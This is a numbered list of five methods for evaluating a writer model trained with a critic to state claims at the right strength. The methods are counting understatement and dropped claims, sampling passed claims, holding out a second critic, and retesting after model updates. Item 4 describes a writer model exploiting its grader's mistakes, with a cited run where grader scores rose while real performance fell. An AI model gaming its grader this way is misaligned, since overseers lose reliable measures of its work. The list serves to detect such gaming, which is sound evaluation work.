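1. **Measure understatement beside overstatement.** People label a sample of claims as too strong, fitting or too weak for their evidence. Suppose training cuts overstated claims from 20% to 5% but raises understated ones from 5% to 35%. The share that fits has fallen from 75% to 60%, although the overstatement rate alone looks like a success.
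2. **Compare each draft with its revision.** The tracking labels of Liao and colleagues record whether a claim was kept, strengthened, weakened, limited to the tested settings, retracted or dropped. Dropped claims need their own count because they leave nothing in the final text to label.
3. **Re-label a random sample at regular intervals.** It should include claims that the critic passed, since checking only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but no misses. Even if 100 passed claims contain no overstatement, the true rate among passed claims could still be as high as 3%.
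4. **Keep a second critic out of training.** If the training critic's scores keep improving while the second critic's do not, the writer may be exploiting mistakes. In one of the runs with GPT-4o-mini by Mahmoud and colleagues, performance on a separate medical test peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the grader's scores had kept rising. Saving earlier versions of the writer lets the team go back to one from before the decline.
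5. **Retest whenever the writer model changes.** Across all paragraph types, GPT-5.6-sol added 0.31 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words and GPT-6-astra added 0.94, so a threshold chosen for one version may not suit the next. Another round of training also counts as a change. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of texts cannot distinguish a bias that has gone from one that has moved to another feature. The retest therefore needs new text from the updated writer, with length, confidence and omissions measured as well as overstatement.
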